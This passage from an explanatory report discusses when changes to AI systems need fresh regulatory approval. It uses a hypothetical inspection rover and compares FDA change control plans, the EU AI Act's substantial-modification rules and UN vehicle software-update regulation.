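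Faster tools do little to shorten that work. Suppose AJPF needs ten minutes to re-check the inspection rover's agent and the reviewer needs 30 days to accept the result. Making AJPF a hundred times faster would save less than ten minutes. The reviewer also has to repeat the work after every significant change. Even when a proof shows that a change is safe, as Gordon's does for deleting an action, the reviewer has to agree that it applies to this agent.

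### Classifying a change

Not every change needs a new approval. A team can find out which ones do in four steps:

1. Describe the change, including any alterations to settings, safeguards and human supervision.
2. Trace which requirements it affects, and which evidence for them.
3. Repeat the affected checks.
4. Compare the result with the version that the outside body last approved, and decide whether its approval still covers the agent.

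The first step has to include more than code. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), written for a European research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that uses software to rank job applicants. The personnel department uses controls supplied by the vendor to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. These changes may alter the risk to applicants even though the code and the training data stay the same.

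Suppose the operators of the waste store add two waypoints in a new aisle to the rover's patrol. Separately, the engineers replace the neural network that detects obstacles with one of a different design. The table shows how each change affects the evidence for the original approval.

| Evidence | New patrol route | New obstacle detector |
|---|---|---|
| AJPF's result on the agent's choices | Repeat with the added waypoints | Still valid if the detector sends the same yes-or-no percepts |
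| Accuracy of the map | Survey the new aisle | Still valid |
| Accuracy of obstacle reports | Test in the lighting of the new aisle | Repeat in full |
| Distance at which the fallback takes over | Measure braking on the new floor | Measure any added delay |
| Rangefinder monitor | Test in the new aisle | Check that one failed sensor can't disable both the detector and the monitor |
| Battery charge for the return | Recalculate for the longer route | Measure the detector's power use |

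The new route doesn't change the rover's purpose. If the approval covers patrols anywhere in the store and the rover passes all the repeated checks, the team can probably record the change and start using the route. If the approval covers only the existing aisles, the team needs a new approval even if the rover passes every check.

Replacing the detector is harder to treat as a routine change. The evidence on obstacle detection comes from the previous network, so the outside body has not assessed the one the rover now relies on. The team will probably need a new approval unless the original one allowed for this kind of replacement.

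### Approving changes before they happen

An approval can provide for future changes if the team describes them in its first application, together with the method for checking each one. When the team later makes one of these changes, it applies the agreed method and keeps the records, but it doesn't have to wait for another decision. For the rover, such a plan might contain:

- **The changes:** retraining the detector on photographs of new drums, with the same network design, camera and percepts, and adding patrol routes of up to 20 waypoints on level floors.
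- **The method:** an AJPF run for each new route, and for each retrained detector a test on photographs that the engineers never use for training, with a fixed limit on missed obstacles.
- **The effects:** an assessment of what could go wrong, for example that a detector trained on new drums gets worse at recognising old ones.

This plan would not cover a new camera, an additional percept such as "unknown", or work in another store. It would cover retraining the detector, but not if the retrained detector misses too many obstacles. The replacement detector in the table would also need separate approval because its design is different.

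The limit on missed obstacles has to stay fixed. If each version could miss 0.1 percentage points more obstacles than the one before, ten versions could add a full percentage point without any of them breaking the rule.

Preparing and reviewing the plan also takes work. Suppose this work takes 60 person-days, a separate approval takes 15, and a change covered by the plan takes 3. The plan then saves 12 person-days per change, so it recovers the initial effort after five changes. That would take five years for a rover that changes once a year and five months for one that changes every month.

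### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this arrangement a predetermined change control plan. It lets manufacturers of AI-enabled devices avoid a new marketing submission for each significant modification, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*.

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have the three parts used in the rover example: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device. An application can include a plan under any of the FDA's three main routes to market: 510(k) for devices similar to one already on sale, De Novo for new kinds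 of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval for the devices with the highest risk.

Some modifications still require a new submission, and the guidance includes a flowchart for identifying them (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA's announcement of the guidance gives no figures on how many manufacturers use these plans or how long reviewing them takes, so a manufacturer can't use it to estimate how much time a plan would save.

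### AI systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to show that their systems meet its requirements, through a procedure called a conformity assessment. The provider has to carry out a new assessment after a substantial modification. According to Schnurr, a change is a substantial modification if the first assessment did not foresee or plan it, and if it either affects compliance with the requirements or modifies the purpose for which the system was assessed. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example, and switching to a detector with a different network design comes close to a change of software architecture.

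Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, if a system continues to learn in use, a change to the system or its performance is not a substantial modification when the provider determined the change at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this learning as automatic adaptation, so the exception may not apply when engineers retrain the rover's detector themselves. Their retraining may still not count as a substantial modification, because the general definition excludes changes that were foreseen in the first assessment. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

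For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and education, providers carry out the new assessment themselves. Outside review is more likely for biometric systems and for products that already need it under other EU laws. Schnurr also cites the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect. A team can therefore reuse earlier results in its application if it can show which aspects are unaffected.

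None of these duties applies yet, so there is no record of how long re-assessment takes under the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the duties to start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws.

The same regulation moves machinery out of the Act's main regime. The rover, as a wheeled robot, probably counts as machinery, so it would have to meet AI requirements under the EU's Machinery Regulation instead. The Commission must add those requirements so that they apply by 2 August 2028. According to Schnurr, the Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027 and has a similar definition of substantial modification.

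### Software updates for road vehicles

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) focuses on the manufacturer's procedures for handling updates. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its software update management system. According to Intecs Solutions (2021), an Italian engineering company, the certificate is valid for at most three years unless extended.

The certificate doesn't approve the updates themselves, so the manufacturer has to assess whether each one, delivered over the air or by cable in a workshop, affects the vehicle's existing approval. If it does, the approval may need an extension. The software company itemis explains that an identification number called the RXSWIN helps with this, because it stands for the software versions on which the approval depends.

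A vehicle manufacturer doesn't have to predict its updates, since it can install any update that doesn't affect its existing approvals. An FDA plan, by contrast, covers only the modifications it describes, but these can include changes significant enough that they would otherwise need a new submission.

The regulation covers cars, lorries, trailers and agricultural vehicles that permit software updates, according to the edition published by the Gulf states' standards body (GSO, 2024). It doesn't cover an indoor rover, but a team could copy its practice of recording which approvals depend on which software.

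The rules are changing too. In November 2025 the UN's World Forum for vehicle regulations adopted a new series of amendments (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments*, 2025). According to the European Commission (2025), adopted amendments enter into force unless a blocking minority of countries objects within six months of notification. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises non-binding guidance, proposed to accompany the amendments, on how a manufacturer can demonstrate compliance through documents, presentations and an audit.

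### The dispute over small changes

The case for re-approval is that changes that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose the rover's fallback takes over at 2.0 metres from a drum, and the rover needs 1.9 metres at top speed. The new detector delays the switch by 0.08 seconds, which adds 8 centimetres. The smoother floor in the new aisle reduces the braking deceleration from 0.5 to 0.46 metres per second squared, which adds almost 9 centimetres. The 2.0 metres is still enough with either change alone, but with both the rover needs 2.07 metres, and the fallback may take over too late.

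One team can avoid this by recalculating the distance for the whole rover after each change. That is harder when different companies supply the parts. In an example from Schnurr, a hospital uses an AI system that estimates the risk of surgery. A second system uses the estimate when suggesting doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. The supplier of the first system retrains it on newer patients, as its approved plan allows, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. But the other suppliers tested their systems with the old estimates, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. There may have been no substantial modification to any of the three. A plan for the first system should therefore name the systems that use its output and require tests with them, and someone has to be responsible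 for the combination.

The case against re-approval is that a known fault can stay in service while its correction awaits approval. If an outside body had taken 30 days to approve Waymo's correction for the school-bus fault, the first vehicles would have received it no earlier than 5 December 2025, instead of on 5 November. Frequent re-approval also encourages manufacturers to save up changes for a single application, which delays the changes that are ready first.

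The EU's transitional rules create a similar incentive. A high-risk system already on the market when the new duties begin generally has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A provider may therefore put off an improvement to avoid a full assessment. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

Waymo's experience also supports the other side, since an outside reviewer who looked at the whole vehicle might have noticed that the new prediction software affected another feature. Nobody knows whether one would have, so the case can't settle the dispute.

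How much re-approval a change needs depends largely on whether the team can show what it affects. Retraining the same detector for a new colour of drum is a good candidate for approval in advance, because the team can specify the possible effects and test for them. A new detector design that also alters the timing and shares a sensor with a monitor should have an outside review. For urgent faults, the plan can include restrictions that the operators may impose at once, such as a lower top speed or a closed aisle. The team should test these restrictions in advance, since a rover that stops in the wrong aisle may block the way out.
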